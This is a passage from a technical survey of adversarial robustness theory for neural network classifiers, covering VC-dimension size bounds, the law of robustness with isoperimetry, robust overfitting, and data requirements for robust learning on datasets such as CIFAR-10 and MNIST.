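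The last step converts the bound on VC dimension into a bound on the number of parameters. A ReLU network with W parameters has VC dimension at most of order W², apart from a logarithmic factor that does not matter for this network. Since W = M³, M⁶ must be at least proportional to n, so M grows at least as fast as K^((d−1)/6). For non-uniform distributions, the balance condition multiplies the 10% error by μ. In the ℓ2 norm, the proof replaces the grid with points in a ball that are at least 2ε apart.

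The argument relies on only one property of ReLU networks, which is that their VC dimension is bounded by a polynomial in the number of parameters. Theorem 4.5 therefore extends the exponential bound to all models with this property, including networks with sigmoid or piecewise polynomial units. It does not cover sine functions, whose VC dimension has no such limit. The type of unit can matter a lot even without an adversary. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025) show this in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, using n points along a line with alternating labels. A two-layer ReLU network needs at least n/2 units to classify them all, but a single sine unit is enough.

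### How large the bounds are

With 2ε = 0.1, the lower bound grows as 10^((d−1)/6). Ignoring constants, that is about 46 parameters at d = 11 and a billion at d = 55. At d = 3,072, the number of coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 10^512, so nobody could build a robust network if photographs resembled the grid.

The exponent could be improved if the proof used the fact that the larger network has only about M layers. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues would then limit the network's VC dimension to order M⁴ log M, and the exponent would be close to (d−1)/4.

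The size bound is exponential, but the guaranteed error is modest. A robust error of 10% still allows 90% robust accuracy, far above the 61.6% that Crawford and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The counting argument works for any error below 25%, with a smaller constant in the size bound, but even that would not account for all of the ResNet-50's 38.4% robust error.

Theorem 3.3 shows that for any two classes at least 2ε apart, some ReLU network of size at most about (1/((1−c)ε))^d, up to smaller factors, has zero robust error at radius cε. The proof approximates the distance-ratio classifier f∗. After a perturbation of at most cε, f∗ still has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1 − c, so any network that differs from f∗ by less than 1 − c everywhere is robust. Because f∗ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε, it changes by at most 1 − c over a distance of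 (1−c)ε. A network can therefore approximate it piece by piece on cells of roughly that width, and the cube contains about (1/((1−c)ε))^d of them.

With 2ε = 0.1 and c = 1/2, this comes to 40^d, or about 4 × 10^17 parameters at d = 11, compared with 46 from the lower bound. Under both bounds the worst case is exponential in d, but they leave a very wide range for the size actually needed.

### Data of low effective dimension

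Real images occupy only part of the cube. Li and colleagues cite a study in which each 784-pixel MNIST digit could be reduced to about 10 numbers. They therefore also consider data on a k-dimensional manifold, a smooth curved surface inside the d-dimensional cube, where k is the effective dimension.

For manifolds that satisfy a technical smoothness condition, Theorem 5.5 gives an upper bound of about (√d/((1−c)ε))^k̃ on the required network size, where k̃ is at most proportional to k·log d. The proof covers the manifold with small patches, projects each patch onto about k̃ dimensions while nearly preserving distances, approximates f∗ there, and joins the pieces. For fixed d, the exponent now grows with k, which can make the bound far smaller if k is much smaller than d.

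However, the theorem assumes that the adversary stays on the manifold. If the manifold consists of natural images, a perturbed digit would have to be a natural digit too. The usual attacks change every pixel independently, without this restriction, so the theorem does not show that a network of this size would withstand them.

Theorem 5.8 gives a lower bound that grows as (2ε·√(d/k))^(−k/2), again ignoring constants. This bound is weak when k is small compared with d. For d = 784, k = 10 and 2ε = 0.1, it is about 2 parameters. Its proof also places arbitrary labels directly on well-separated points of the manifold and uses only the network's outputs at those points. The same bound therefore holds for networks that are accurate but not robust, so it does not show that robustness requires a larger network.

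Robustness does require extra parameters for some data of effective dimension k. If all but k coordinates are constant, the grid example works as before, with k in place of d. But for k = 10 and 2ε = 0.1, the lower bound is only about 32 parameters. If photographs have such a low effective dimension, the lower bound does not rule out robust networks of any practical size, but the upper bound does not guarantee that one exists.

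### Arbitrary labels and natural ones

The hard labelling φ has no pattern. Li and colleagues prove only that such a labelling exists, but their method implies that almost every labelling is hard. A class whose VC dimension is at most n/20 can produce at most about 2^(0.29n) labellings of the grid. Each of these agrees with at most about 2^(0.47n) labellings on at least 90% of the points. The class can therefore match at most 2^(0.76n) of the 2^n labellings this closely, a fraction that vanishes as n grows.

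Natural labels are not drawn at random from all possible labellings, so this does not make hard labellings likely in nature. Suppose φ instead follows a checkerboard pattern on the same grid, so that the label depends on whether the sum of the grid positions is odd or even. The hyperplane is as fragile as before, but a ReLU network can compute the label by rounding each coordinate to the nearest grid value, adding the results and applying a zigzag function to the sum. For d = 55 and K = 10, this takes fewer than 5,000 parameters, compared with a billion for the hard labelling. The two cases have the same grid, separation and attack, and differ only in the regularity of φ.

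Object categories are surely more regular than coin tosses. Nearby images usually show the same thing, and a cat remains a cat when it moves across the picture. No theorem establishes how much such regularities reduce the size required for a robust network. Li and colleagues say it is an open problem which reasonable assumptions would allow polynomial-size networks to achieve low robust test error.

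The grid example is also an extreme case of hypothesis A, that robust learning takes more data. If φ is random, a learner can infer the label of an unseen grid point only from the last coordinate, which the adversary can erase. A learner that has seen half of the grid can therefore only guess on the other half, so its expected robust error is at least 25%, however large its network is. At d = 11 and K = 10, half of the grid is 5 billion examples.

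Yu and colleagues relate network size to data more generally. They show that some tasks solvable by two-layer ReLU networks with W units and d-dimensional inputs require on the order of W·d training examples. With fewer, some network that fits the training data as well as possible still has poor accuracy on new data. This is a worst-case result about standard accuracy, but it suggests that tasks whose robust solution is exponentially large may require too much data as well as too many parameters.

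### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, robust test performance can get worse while the robust training loss keeps falling. *Does Order Matter* (2026) calls this robust overfitting, and lists the theorem of Li and colleagues among the explanations for why robustness on new data is hard to achieve. Binghui Li, the first author of that theorem, studied robust overfitting with Yuanzhi Li in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023). They use the term for the resulting gap between robust training and test error, and ask why standard test accuracy stays high at the same time.

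Li and Li construct a classifier from an accurate but fragile network. Within the perturbation radius of each of the N training examples, the classifier gives that example's label. Elsewhere, it gives the original network's answer. It is accurate on new inputs and robust on the training set, but still fragile on new inputs. If the original network has polynomial size, this change adds only about N·d parameters, up to logarithmic factors, whereas a classifier that is also robust on new inputs needs exponential size in the worst case. Li and Li suggest that adversarial training may produce the smaller classifier for this reason.

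They say their exponential bound extends the earlier theorem from classes divided by a hyperplane to any task with an accurate classifier of polynomial size. But the bound means only that at least one such task is hard. The grid example is already one, since a hyperplane classifies it accurately and is very small.

In the second half of their paper, they analyse how a two-layer network learns from inputs divided into patches, and their analysis points to a different cause. One patch contains a signal whose direction gives the label, and the others contain random noise. During adversarial training, the network first learns part of the signal. But the attack removes nearly all of the signal from the training inputs, so the network later reduces its loss mainly by memorizing the noise in each example. It ends with almost no robust training error but a robust test error of at least about one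 half.

A very small classifier can be robust on this task. The adversary in their analysis can only shift the signal patch along the signal's direction, by less than the signal's strength, and the noise has no component in that direction. So a linear rule that sums this component over all patches is always right, even under attack. Robust overfitting can therefore occur even when a very small robust classifier exists, so observing it in real networks is not evidence that they are too small.

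### Data for which small robust networks exist

Two other analyses describe data on which networks of polynomial size are provably robust. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) uses sparse coding, a common model of images and sound in which each input combines a few patterns from a dictionary of d patterns, possibly with added noise. About k patterns are present in any one input, each with a strength of at least 1/√k, and the label depends on a weighted sum of the strengths.

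Without noise, a linear classifier can compute this sum exactly, but an adversary can flip most of its answers with an ℓ2 change of order 1/√d by adding a tiny amount of every pattern at once. A more robust classifier first measures how strongly each pattern is present and sets every value below 1/(2√k) to zero, much as rounding removed the perturbation in Nakkiran's Construction 1. It withstands changes much smaller than 1/√k. For d = 10,000 and k = 28, 1/√d is 0.01 and 1/√k is about 0.19.

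Allen-Zhu and Li prove that no linear classifier or low-degree polynomial achieves meaningful robust accuracy on this task. After adversarial training, a two-layer ReLU network with slightly more than d units does. Each unit has d weights, so the network has somewhat more than d² parameters, compared with d for the linear classifier. Hypothesis C is true here, but the increase in size is polynomial.

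*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) studies data on which a network can be robust without extra parameters. Each image consists of patches. A few contain a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ears, and many contain a weak one, such as the texture of its fur. The adversary can erase the weak features or replace them with those of another class, but the strong ones are too large to change much. A network with one filter per class is accurate whether its filters are tuned to the weak features or the strong ones, but it is robust only if they are tuned to the strong ones.

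The two networks differ in how training finds them. Ordinary training mostly picks up the weak features because there are so many of them. Adversarial training starts in the same way, but once the network relies on the weak features, the attack cancels them and the network learns the strong ones instead. Li and Li prove that adversarial training reaches a robust network whose number of filters per class grows only as a power of log d.

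These results depend on assumptions about the data. In the grid example, the adversary can erase the only simple clue to the label, while in the patch model a simple clue always survives. Li and Li also tracked adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers, and found that it strengthened robust features and suppressed non-robust ones, as their theory predicts. They did not test the patch model's assumption that robust features are strong enough to classify every image on real photographs.

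## The view that fitting data smoothly takes more parameters: the law of robustness

In the tasks of Nakkiran and of Li and colleagues, a robust classifier has to memorize labels that follow no pattern. Real datasets contain some such labels because people make labelling mistakes. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. A network that interpolates, meaning it fits every training label exactly, has memorized these mistakes too.

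The law of robustness is a theorem that interpolating n examples smoothly, with a small Lipschitz constant, takes roughly n·d parameters, where d is the number of input coordinates. Without the smoothness requirement, roughly n parameters are enough. This increase is far smaller than the exponential one that Li and colleagues proved for a specially built task, but the theorem applies to almost any kind of model and to any noisy training set whose inputs have isoperimetry.

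### The conjecture for two-layer networks

The law began as a conjecture. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered networks with m neurons,

f(x) = a₁·ψ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_m·ψ(w_m·x + b_m)

where ψ is a fixed function such as ReLU. Their data are n random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, each with a label of +1 or −1 decided by a coin toss. They conjectured that, with high probability, every such network that fits all n labels has

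Lipschitz constant ≥ c·√(n/m)

for some constant c, however large its weights are. Each neuron has about d parameters, and about n/d neurons are enough to fit the labels. By the conjecture, a network that small has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √d. Bringing the constant down to order 1 takes about n neurons, which is one per example instead of one per d examples.

With n neurons, a smooth fit is easy to write down. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly perpendicular to one another, so they are about √2 apart. Bubeck and colleagues use

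f(x) = the sum over i of 10·yᵢ·ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9)

Neuron i is zero except in a small cap around xᵢ, and at xᵢ it contributes yᵢ. The caps don't overlap, so the Lipschitz constant on the sphere is at most 10. If the conjecture is right, no two-layer network with far fewer neurons can fit the data as smoothly as this crude solution, which uses one neuron per example.

Bubeck and colleagues proved the conjecture when n is about d. A network with m neurons depends on its input only through the m numbers wⱼ·x. Between an example labelled +1 and one labelled −1, the output falls by 2 over a distance of at most 2, so somewhere its slope in that direction is at least 1. But the direction is random, and only about m/d of its squared length lies in the m directions that affect the output. The slope within those m directions must therefore be at least of order √(d/m).

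For larger n, they proved the conjecture only for polynomial ψ and the smallest networks that can fit the data. They also proved a weaker inequality for all Lipschitz ψ that replaces the Lipschitz constant with an upper bound computed from the sizes of the weight matrices. This bound can be much too high, because it doesn't depend on which neurons are active at a given input.

They trained two-layer ReLU networks on random labels and recorded the steepest slope among 1,000 random inputs. As d rose from 10 to 5,000 with n = 10,000 examples, this slope stayed roughly constant in networks with n neurons and grew in proportion to √d in networks with 10n/d neurons. This matches the conjecture, but the steepest slope at random inputs can be well below the true Lipschitz constant, and training may miss smoother solutions.

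Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, soon proved the inequality for networks with bounded weights. The case of arbitrary weights stayed open until Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the inequality for ReLU and other piecewise linear units, up to a logarithmic factor.

### The universal law

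In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a much more general result, which covers networks of any depth and models that are not networks at all. Their theorem considers n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), drawn independently from one distribution, with labels between −1 and 1, and a class of functions with p parameters. It makes four assumptions:

- The noise level is positive. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known, E[Var(y | x)].
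- The parameters are bounded, by at most a polynomial in n and d, and the output depends on them smoothly. Moving the parameters by a distance t changes the output by at most J·t at every input, for some J that is also at most polynomial.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do.
- The training error is below the noise level by some margin Δ > 0, so that the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² is at most σ² − Δ.

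Then, with high probability, every function f in the class that meets the last condition has

Lipschitz constant of f ≥ Δ·√(nd/p)

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. A two-layer network has p ≈ m·d parameters, which turns the bound into the conjectured √(n/m). The limit on the size of the parameters can't be dropped in general, since Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law.

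Suppose a model exactly fits coin-toss labels on n = 10,000 points in d = 100 dimensions. Then σ² and Δ are both 1, and the bound, ignoring constants and logarithms, is √(1,000,000/p).

| Parameters | Neurons, if the model is a two-layer network | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

Lowering the bound on the Lipschitz constant by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many parameters. If a function with a Lipschitz constant of 10 outputs ±1 at some input, its smoothness guarantees that the sign stays the same only when the input changes by less than 0.1, although typical inputs are 1.4 apart.

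The table shows how the bound scales, not its size. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a proof with explicit constants, which Peter did not try to optimize. They include a factor of 1/512, which would reduce the table's first entry from 10 to below 0.02. This version also applies only when there are more than 11,000 examples. The law therefore can't rule out a particular network with a given number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke's own estimates for MNIST and for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, are also based on the scaling.

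### Isoperimetry

A distribution in d dimensions satisfies isoperimetry with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P[ |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2·exp(−d·t² / (2cL²))

where E f is the mean of f. For fixed L, a function's values crowd ever more closely around their mean as d grows. With d = 100 and c = L = 1, the output differs from its mean by more than 0.5 on at most 7 inputs in a million.

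The simplest case is the function f(x) = x₁ on the unit sphere. It ranges from −1 to 1, but the squares of the d coordinates add to 1, so x₁ typically has a size of about 1/√d, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions. Nearly the whole sphere lies close to the equator, where x₁ = 0. Isoperimetry extends this from single coordinates to all smooth functions. It holds for uniform distributions on spheres and cubes and for Gaussian distributions, if scaled so that inputs have a length of about 1.

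Under isoperimetry, a function that takes the values +1 and −1 equally often must have a Lipschitz constant of order √d. If two equally common classes are at least 2ε apart, the distance-ratio classifier f∗ equals +1 on one and −1 on the other, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε. So ε can be at most about 1.2·√(c/d), which means the classes have to be close together. The theorem avoids this restriction by allowing mixtures of isoperimetric distributions. The pictures of each class can then form a separate distribution, far from the others, and isoperimetry limits only how much a smooth function varies within a class.

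The factor d in the number of parameters comes from isoperimetry, and without it Wu and colleagues obtain only a bound of √(n/p). Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* instead attributes the extra parameters to the large distances between random points on a sphere, but those distances explain why a smooth fit exists at all.

### Why a smooth fit needs many parameters

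The proof first shows that beating the noise level means following the noise. Write each label as yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + zᵢ, where g(x) is the average label at input x and zᵢ is the noise. The function g misses every label by exactly the noise, so its training error is about σ². For any other function f,

(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² = (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² − 2zᵢ·(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) + zᵢ²

The first term on the right is never negative, and the last averages about σ². If the left side averages at most σ² − Δ, the middle term has to make up the difference, so zᵢ·(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) must average at least about Δ/2. Because g doesn't depend on the noise, zᵢ·g(xᵢ) averages almost zero. So zᵢ·f(xᵢ) must also average at least about Δ/2, which means f correlates with the noise.

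A smooth function chosen before the data are drawn is very unlikely to do this. By isoperimetry, f(xᵢ) equals the mean of f plus a deviation of typical size L/√d. The mean contributes little, since the noise terms mostly cancel when they are all multiplied by the same number. The products of the noise and the deviations also cancel in part, and their sum over n examples is typically about L·√(n/d), whereas it would have to reach order Δ·n. The chance of so large a sum falls off like the tail of a normal distribution:

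P[ f beats the noise level by Δ ] ≲ exp(−Δ²·n·d / L²)

up to constants in the exponent. Coin-toss labels give a quick check. At a single input, f is as far as 1 from its mean with a probability of about exp(−d/L²). To fit all n labels, it must be that far away on at least half of them, so the probability is about exp(−nd/L²), again up to constants.

Training picks a function after seeing the data, so the proof has to cover the whole class. If the class contains exp(p) functions, then by a union bound the chance that at least one of them fits the labels is at most exp(p) times the chance for a single function, or exp(p − Δ²nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least Δ²nd/L², and solving for L gives L ≥ Δ·√(nd/p). Like the argument of Li and colleagues, this proof relies on how many functions a model can represent. In the table's example, a single function with L = 1 fits the labels with a probability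 of about exp(−1,000,000), so the class needs about exp(1,000,000) functions to have a reasonable chance of containing one that fits.

The proof treats the mean of f separately because the chance that the noise terms fail to cancel shrinks only like exp(−nΔ²), without the factor d. If the proof multiplied this chance by exp(p), the product would no longer be small once p exceeded n. But if the noise terms do cancel, they cancel for every function in the class, so the proof counts the chance of failure only once.

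Real models have continuous parameters, so they can represent infinitely many functions. Peter replaces these with a finite set by choosing parameter settings spaced Δ/(16J) apart whose functions all have Lipschitz constants below the bound to be proved. Replacing any such function with the nearest chosen one raises the training error by at most Δ/2, so if the original error is Δ below the noise level, the new error is still at least Δ/2 below it. If the parameters lie in a region of diameter W, at most (48WJ/Δ)^p settings are enough. This step uses the bound on the parameters, but W and J affect the result only through a logarithm. For WJ/Δ = 10⁶, there are about exp(17.7p) functions instead of exp(p), and the bound on the Lipschitz constant falls by a factor of about 4.

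The same counting argument applies to fits that need not be smooth. Wu and colleagues observed, and Peter proved with explicit constants, that fitting below the noise level takes at least about nΔ² parameters, however steep the function is allowed to be. Requiring smoothness multiplies this number by d/L².

### Functions that reach the bound

Bubeck and Sellke's bound can hardly be improved, because a sum of bumps comes close to it. If the inputs are at least 1 apart, the function

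f(x) = the sum over i of yᵢ·max(0, 1 − 2‖x − xᵢ‖)

fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Each bump takes d numbers for its centre and one for its label, which makes n(d + 1) parameters in total, or 1,010,000 in the example.

To use fewer parameters, we can project the inputs onto k random directions, stretch the result by √(d/k) to restore its original length, and place the bumps in the k-dimensional space. The function then has about nk parameters. Stretching multiplies its Lipschitz constant by √(d/k), which equals √(nd/p) when p = nk. Varying k traces the whole trade-off curve down to k of order log n, below which some projected inputs come too close together. With k = 10, the example has about 100,000 parameters and, ignoring constant factors, the Lipschitz constant of 3.2 given in the table.

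Less is known about whether two-layer networks can follow this curve. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that they can, and proved it for networks with about n neurons and for the smallest possible networks. The second proof covers only approximate fits with polynomial units, and only certain values of n. For sizes in between, their ReLU networks have Lipschitz constants of order n·log(d)/m instead of √(n/m).

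A model with nd parameters is not necessarily smooth. Wu and colleagues stress that overparameterization is necessary but not sufficient for a smooth fit. Peter cites an analysis in which random-feature models, where training adjusts only the last layer, remain sensitive to small perturbations whatever their size.

### The role of label noise

Without label noise, σ² is zero and training error cannot fall below it, so the law gives no bound. No such bound could hold in general, because if the labels are exactly a smooth linear function of the inputs, d parameters are enough to fit any number of examples. The law therefore describes how many parameters it takes to memorize noise smoothly.

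Fitting data smoothly takes few extra parameters when few labels are wrong. Suppose annotators mislabel 3.3% of the examples at random. For labels of ±1, the noise level is 4 × 0.033 × 0.967, or about 0.13, and Δ can't be larger than that. For a Lipschitz constant of 1, the law requires Δ²nd parameters, which in the example is about 16,000 instead of a million. If some smooth model already fits the correct labels, adding bumps at only the 330 mislabelled inputs nearly matches this, with about 33,000 further parameters.

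The law does not apply to a model whose training error stays at the noise level. The function g has a training error of about σ², and the theorem places no limit on how smooth or how small it may be. Training could produce such a model by ending before the network starts to fit the noise. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training benefits greatly from early stopping. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the robust test error fell to 43.2% partway through training and rose to 51.4% by the end. On ImageNet at 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Early stopping alone matched the gains of nearly all the newer training algorithms they considered.

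These results show that interpolation isn't needed for the best robust test error, and may worsen it. They are weak evidence that the law of robustness explains this, because Rice and colleagues did not compare Lipschitz constants with the noise level, and in Li and Li's analysis of image patches, robust overfitting occurs without any wrong labels.

### Smoothness and robust error

The law is about regression and measures fit by squared error, while a classifier only has to get the sign right. Multiplying a classifier's score by 0.01 makes it 100 times smoother without changing any predicted label, so a law for classifiers has to compare the slope with the size of the score. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives such a law, in which a stable fit also needs on the order of nd parameters.

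The Lipschitz constant is also a worst-case measure. The law implies that a small interpolating model is steep somewhere, but the steep places could be far from most inputs. A model with a large Lipschitz constant can therefore have a low robust error.

A small Lipschitz constant also does not imply good performance on new inputs. The sum of bumps is smooth and fits its training set perfectly, even under small perturbations. But a new random input is typically about 1.4 away from every training input and lies outside all the bumps, where the function outputs 0.

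According to *Does Order Matter*, Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between their law and robust test error a "fantastic" open problem. The paper's first result shows that smoothness can even widen the gap between training and test performance. Under perturbations of up to ε, a function with Lipschitz constant L has a robust squared error on the training set of at most

(√(training error) + L·ε)²

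whereas its robust squared error on new inputs is at least σ², because no function can predict fresh noise. For an exact fit to coin-toss labels with L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the robust error is at most 0.01 in training and at least 1 on new inputs. A rougher function that fits the same labels could have a smaller gap, but only because its robust training error would be higher.

### The law as a generalization bound

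One can also read the proof as a guarantee about new data. It limits how closely the functions in a class can follow random noise, which learning theory commonly measures with the Rademacher complexity. To calculate this, one draws a random sign for each of n inputs, finds the function in the class whose outputs correlate best with the signs, and averages that correlation over many draws. If the average is small, training error and test error are close for every function in the class. Husain and Balle based their proof for two-layer networks on the Rademacher complexity and found it striking that the same quantity also governs smoothness.

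For a class with p parameters, the usual bound on this complexity is of order √(p/n) and is useless once p exceeds n. If every function in the class has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, Bubeck and Sellke's argument improves the bound to order L·√(p/(nd)), plus a small term for the means. With n = 10,000, d = 100, p = 100,000 and L = 1, the usual bound is about 3.2 and the improved one about 0.32. A smooth model can therefore have a meaningful guarantee even with ten times as many parameters as examples.

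The same inequality also gives a generalization guarantee. A smooth model with far fewer than nd parameters can't fit the noise, so its training error is a fair estimate of its test error. For a fixed Lipschitz constant, this guarantee weakens as the model grows. The theorem therefore implies that a model must be large to fit noise and remain smooth, but not that larger models generalize better.

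Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that robustness seems like a prerequisite to generalization. If generalization means standard accuracy, ordinary image classifiers are counterexamples, since they label new images accurately without being robust.

### Depth

The law counts parameters the same way whatever layer they are in, but the number of layers D affects the bound through J. A change to an early weight passes through all the later layers, and each of them can amplify it. J can therefore grow exponentially with D, in which case its logarithm is proportional to D. The bound is then of order √(nd/(pD)), which is somewhat weaker for a deep network than for a shallow one with the same number of parameters. Bubeck and colleagues had hoped for a law that depends on the type of architecture instead of the number of neurons, so that it could predict the best architecture for a given dataset.

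Husain and Balle found a much stronger dependence on depth. For networks with D layers of any width, in which the absolute values of the weights entering each neuron add up to at most B, their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order √(n/(2B)^(2D)). With B = 1 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the bound falls from 50 for one layer to about 0.8 for seven.

Husain and Balle conclude that extra layers drastically reduce the network size needed for robustness. Their theorem shows that a smooth fit within this class takes at least on the order of log n layers. It doesn't show that this many layers are enough, because a weaker lower bound only means that smooth deep networks aren't ruled out, and Husain and Balle don't construct any.

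## The view that size is not the main obstacle

Some researchers doubt that size is the main obstacle to robustness. Their main evidence is that adversarially trained networks of ordinary size can classify nearly all of their training images correctly under attack, yet fail on many new ones. These researchers accept that robustness requires enormous networks on some specially built tasks. For real images, they blame a shortage of data, the lack of an algorithm that finds robust classifiers, or a tendency of gradient descent to converge to fragile ones.

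### Gaps between classes in real images

Yang and colleagues measured the gaps between classes in four image datasets by finding the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. In each dataset, the smallest gap exceeds the 2ε that a robust classifier needs.

| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Smallest gap within the training set | Smallest gap between test and training images | Training gap divided by 2ε |
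|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The figures leave out a few images in the last two datasets, mostly duplicates with conflicting labels. Yang and colleagues expect closer pairs to be rare in larger samples, since they found none between the test and training sets.

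They also checked that networks of standard design can represent a robust classifier for these images. When they used the test images and their labels in training, robust accuracy on those images reached at least 99.9% on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. The result therefore does not show that such networks can learn a robust classifier without the test data.

Without that advantage, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy of about 93% on training images and 44% on test images. Yang and colleagues tried to narrow this gap with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training and adds no parameters. They combined it with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the outputs for an image and its perturbed copy. In the strongest setting of TRADES, dropout raised robust test accuracy from 58.1% to 63.2% on SVHN and from 48.6% to 52.3%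 on CIFAR-10. With plain adversarial training, it did not help on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods. However, the larger of their two MNIST networks was more robust under every training method.

The usual reply is that a robust classifier can exist and still be exponentially large, as in Li and colleagues' grid example. The networks trained on test images are not evidence against this, because they had to be robust only around a finite list of images, which they could memorize.

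Another measurement by Yang and colleagues suggests that photographs are more regular than the grid. When they assigned labels at random, the gaps between differently labelled images shrank, so images of the same class tend to lie closer together than images of different classes. On a grid whose labels are already random, reshuffling the labels would not shrink the gaps in this way. A small network might exploit this regularity, but the measurement does not bound the size it would need.

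### How much more data robustness takes

In the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, a learner can have enough data for accuracy but not for robustness. Suppose inputs have d = 10,000 coordinates. Class +1 has mean θ and class −1 has mean −θ, where each coordinate of θ is 1 or −1. Each input coordinate also has random noise with a standard deviation of 5. From a single example (x, y), the learner forms the weights w = y·x and classifies new inputs by the sign of their weighted sum. This sum times the correct label has a mean of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier errs on about 4 inputs in 100,000.

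But these weights are mostly noise. Their average size is about 4, while the coordinates of θ have size 1. An adversary with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25 lowers the sum by 0.25 times the total size of the weights, or about 10,200, which makes the classifier err about half the time. If the learner averages y·x over four examples, the noise in the weights halves. The same attack then lowers the sum by about 5,400, and the robust error falls to about 3 in 10,000.

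A better algorithm cannot avoid the need for more data. For a random θ, let z be the learner's best estimate of θ after n examples. As long as no coordinate of z exceeds ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract z from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. The two classes then have the same distribution given the training data, so no classifier learned from that data can do better than chance. With noise of order d^(1/4), the coordinates of z stay this small until n reaches order ε²√d/log d. The gap between the amounts of data needed for robust and standard accuracy is therefore polynomial in d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

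In a second task, Schmidt and colleagues found that the right kind of classifier removes the gap. Each coordinate is 1 or −1 and only slightly favours the correct class, as in Nakkiran's Construction 1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 can learn to be robust from just one. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and replacing a network's first layer with fixed thresholding units greatly reduced the data it needed for robustness. The original network could have learned these units itself, so the change only lowered its capacity, and robustness improved because the new structure suited the task better. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference.

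Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved an upper limit on how much data robust learning needs. Suppose the learner has a list of M classifiers and knows that one of them is robust. It can attack every classifier on the training examples and keep the one with the fewest errors. The chance that a non-robust classifier does well on this test shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so a number proportional to log M is enough to rule out all the bad ones. The Gaussian task has essentially 2^d possible directions for θ, so order d examples suffice, although the search may take exponential time.

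The limit is weak when M is huge. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert constructed tasks that take exponentially many examples to learn robustly. As in Nakkiran's Construction 2, the label is an arbitrary function φ of d − 1 random signs, and the remaining coordinate is a faint copy of the label. A learner with 50,000 examples in 23 dimensions has seen at most 1.2% of the 4.2 million sign patterns. Once an adversary erases the faint copy, the learner's accuracy averages less than 51% over all choices of φ. There are 2^(2^(d−1)) such functions, and the logarithm of that number is exponential in d, so the two theorems are consistent.

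This example is no better evidence for a shortage of data than for a shortage of capacity. A classifier that takes s bits to write down is one of at most 2^s, so by the theorem of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, a number of examples proportional to s is enough to find a robust one. So if a family of tasks needs exponentially many examples, then for some of those tasks every robust classifier must be exponentially long. A milder shortage of data is possible for real images. A robust network with a million 32-bit parameters would take 32 million bits to write down, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The theorem does not guarantee that 50,000 images are enough to find such a network, even if one exists.

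Prach and Lampert looked for a similar pattern in CIFAR-10 by splitting the images into principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 of the 3,072 components leaves only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network still reached 85% test accuracy without them. With only the first 16, which hold 72% of the variance, networks could fit the training set but reached only 43% test accuracy. The strong features therefore generalize poorly, and many of the useful ones are too faint for a robust classifier to use.

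When they then removed only components 17 to 512, standard accuracy was 86% but robust accuracy was 35%. Results on complete images are less extreme, since another of their networks was certifiably robust on 61.7% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. They also found that doubling the training set reliably added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy.

### Two readings of robust overfitting

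Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on SVHN as well as on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Robust test error on SVHN rose from a low of 39.0% to 45.6% by the end of training. Penalties on large weights and two common ways of altering the training images reduced the overfitting, but none of them did significantly better than early stopping.

Prach and Lampert went further in fitting the training data. They used networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 to certify robustness. After 3,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, one such network had almost perfect certified accuracy on that set at an ℓ2 radius of 1, about seven times the usual radius. Its accuracy on test images was much lower. They conclude that "capacity is not the current bottleneck" with the present amount of data, but they expect larger models would help if there were far more images.

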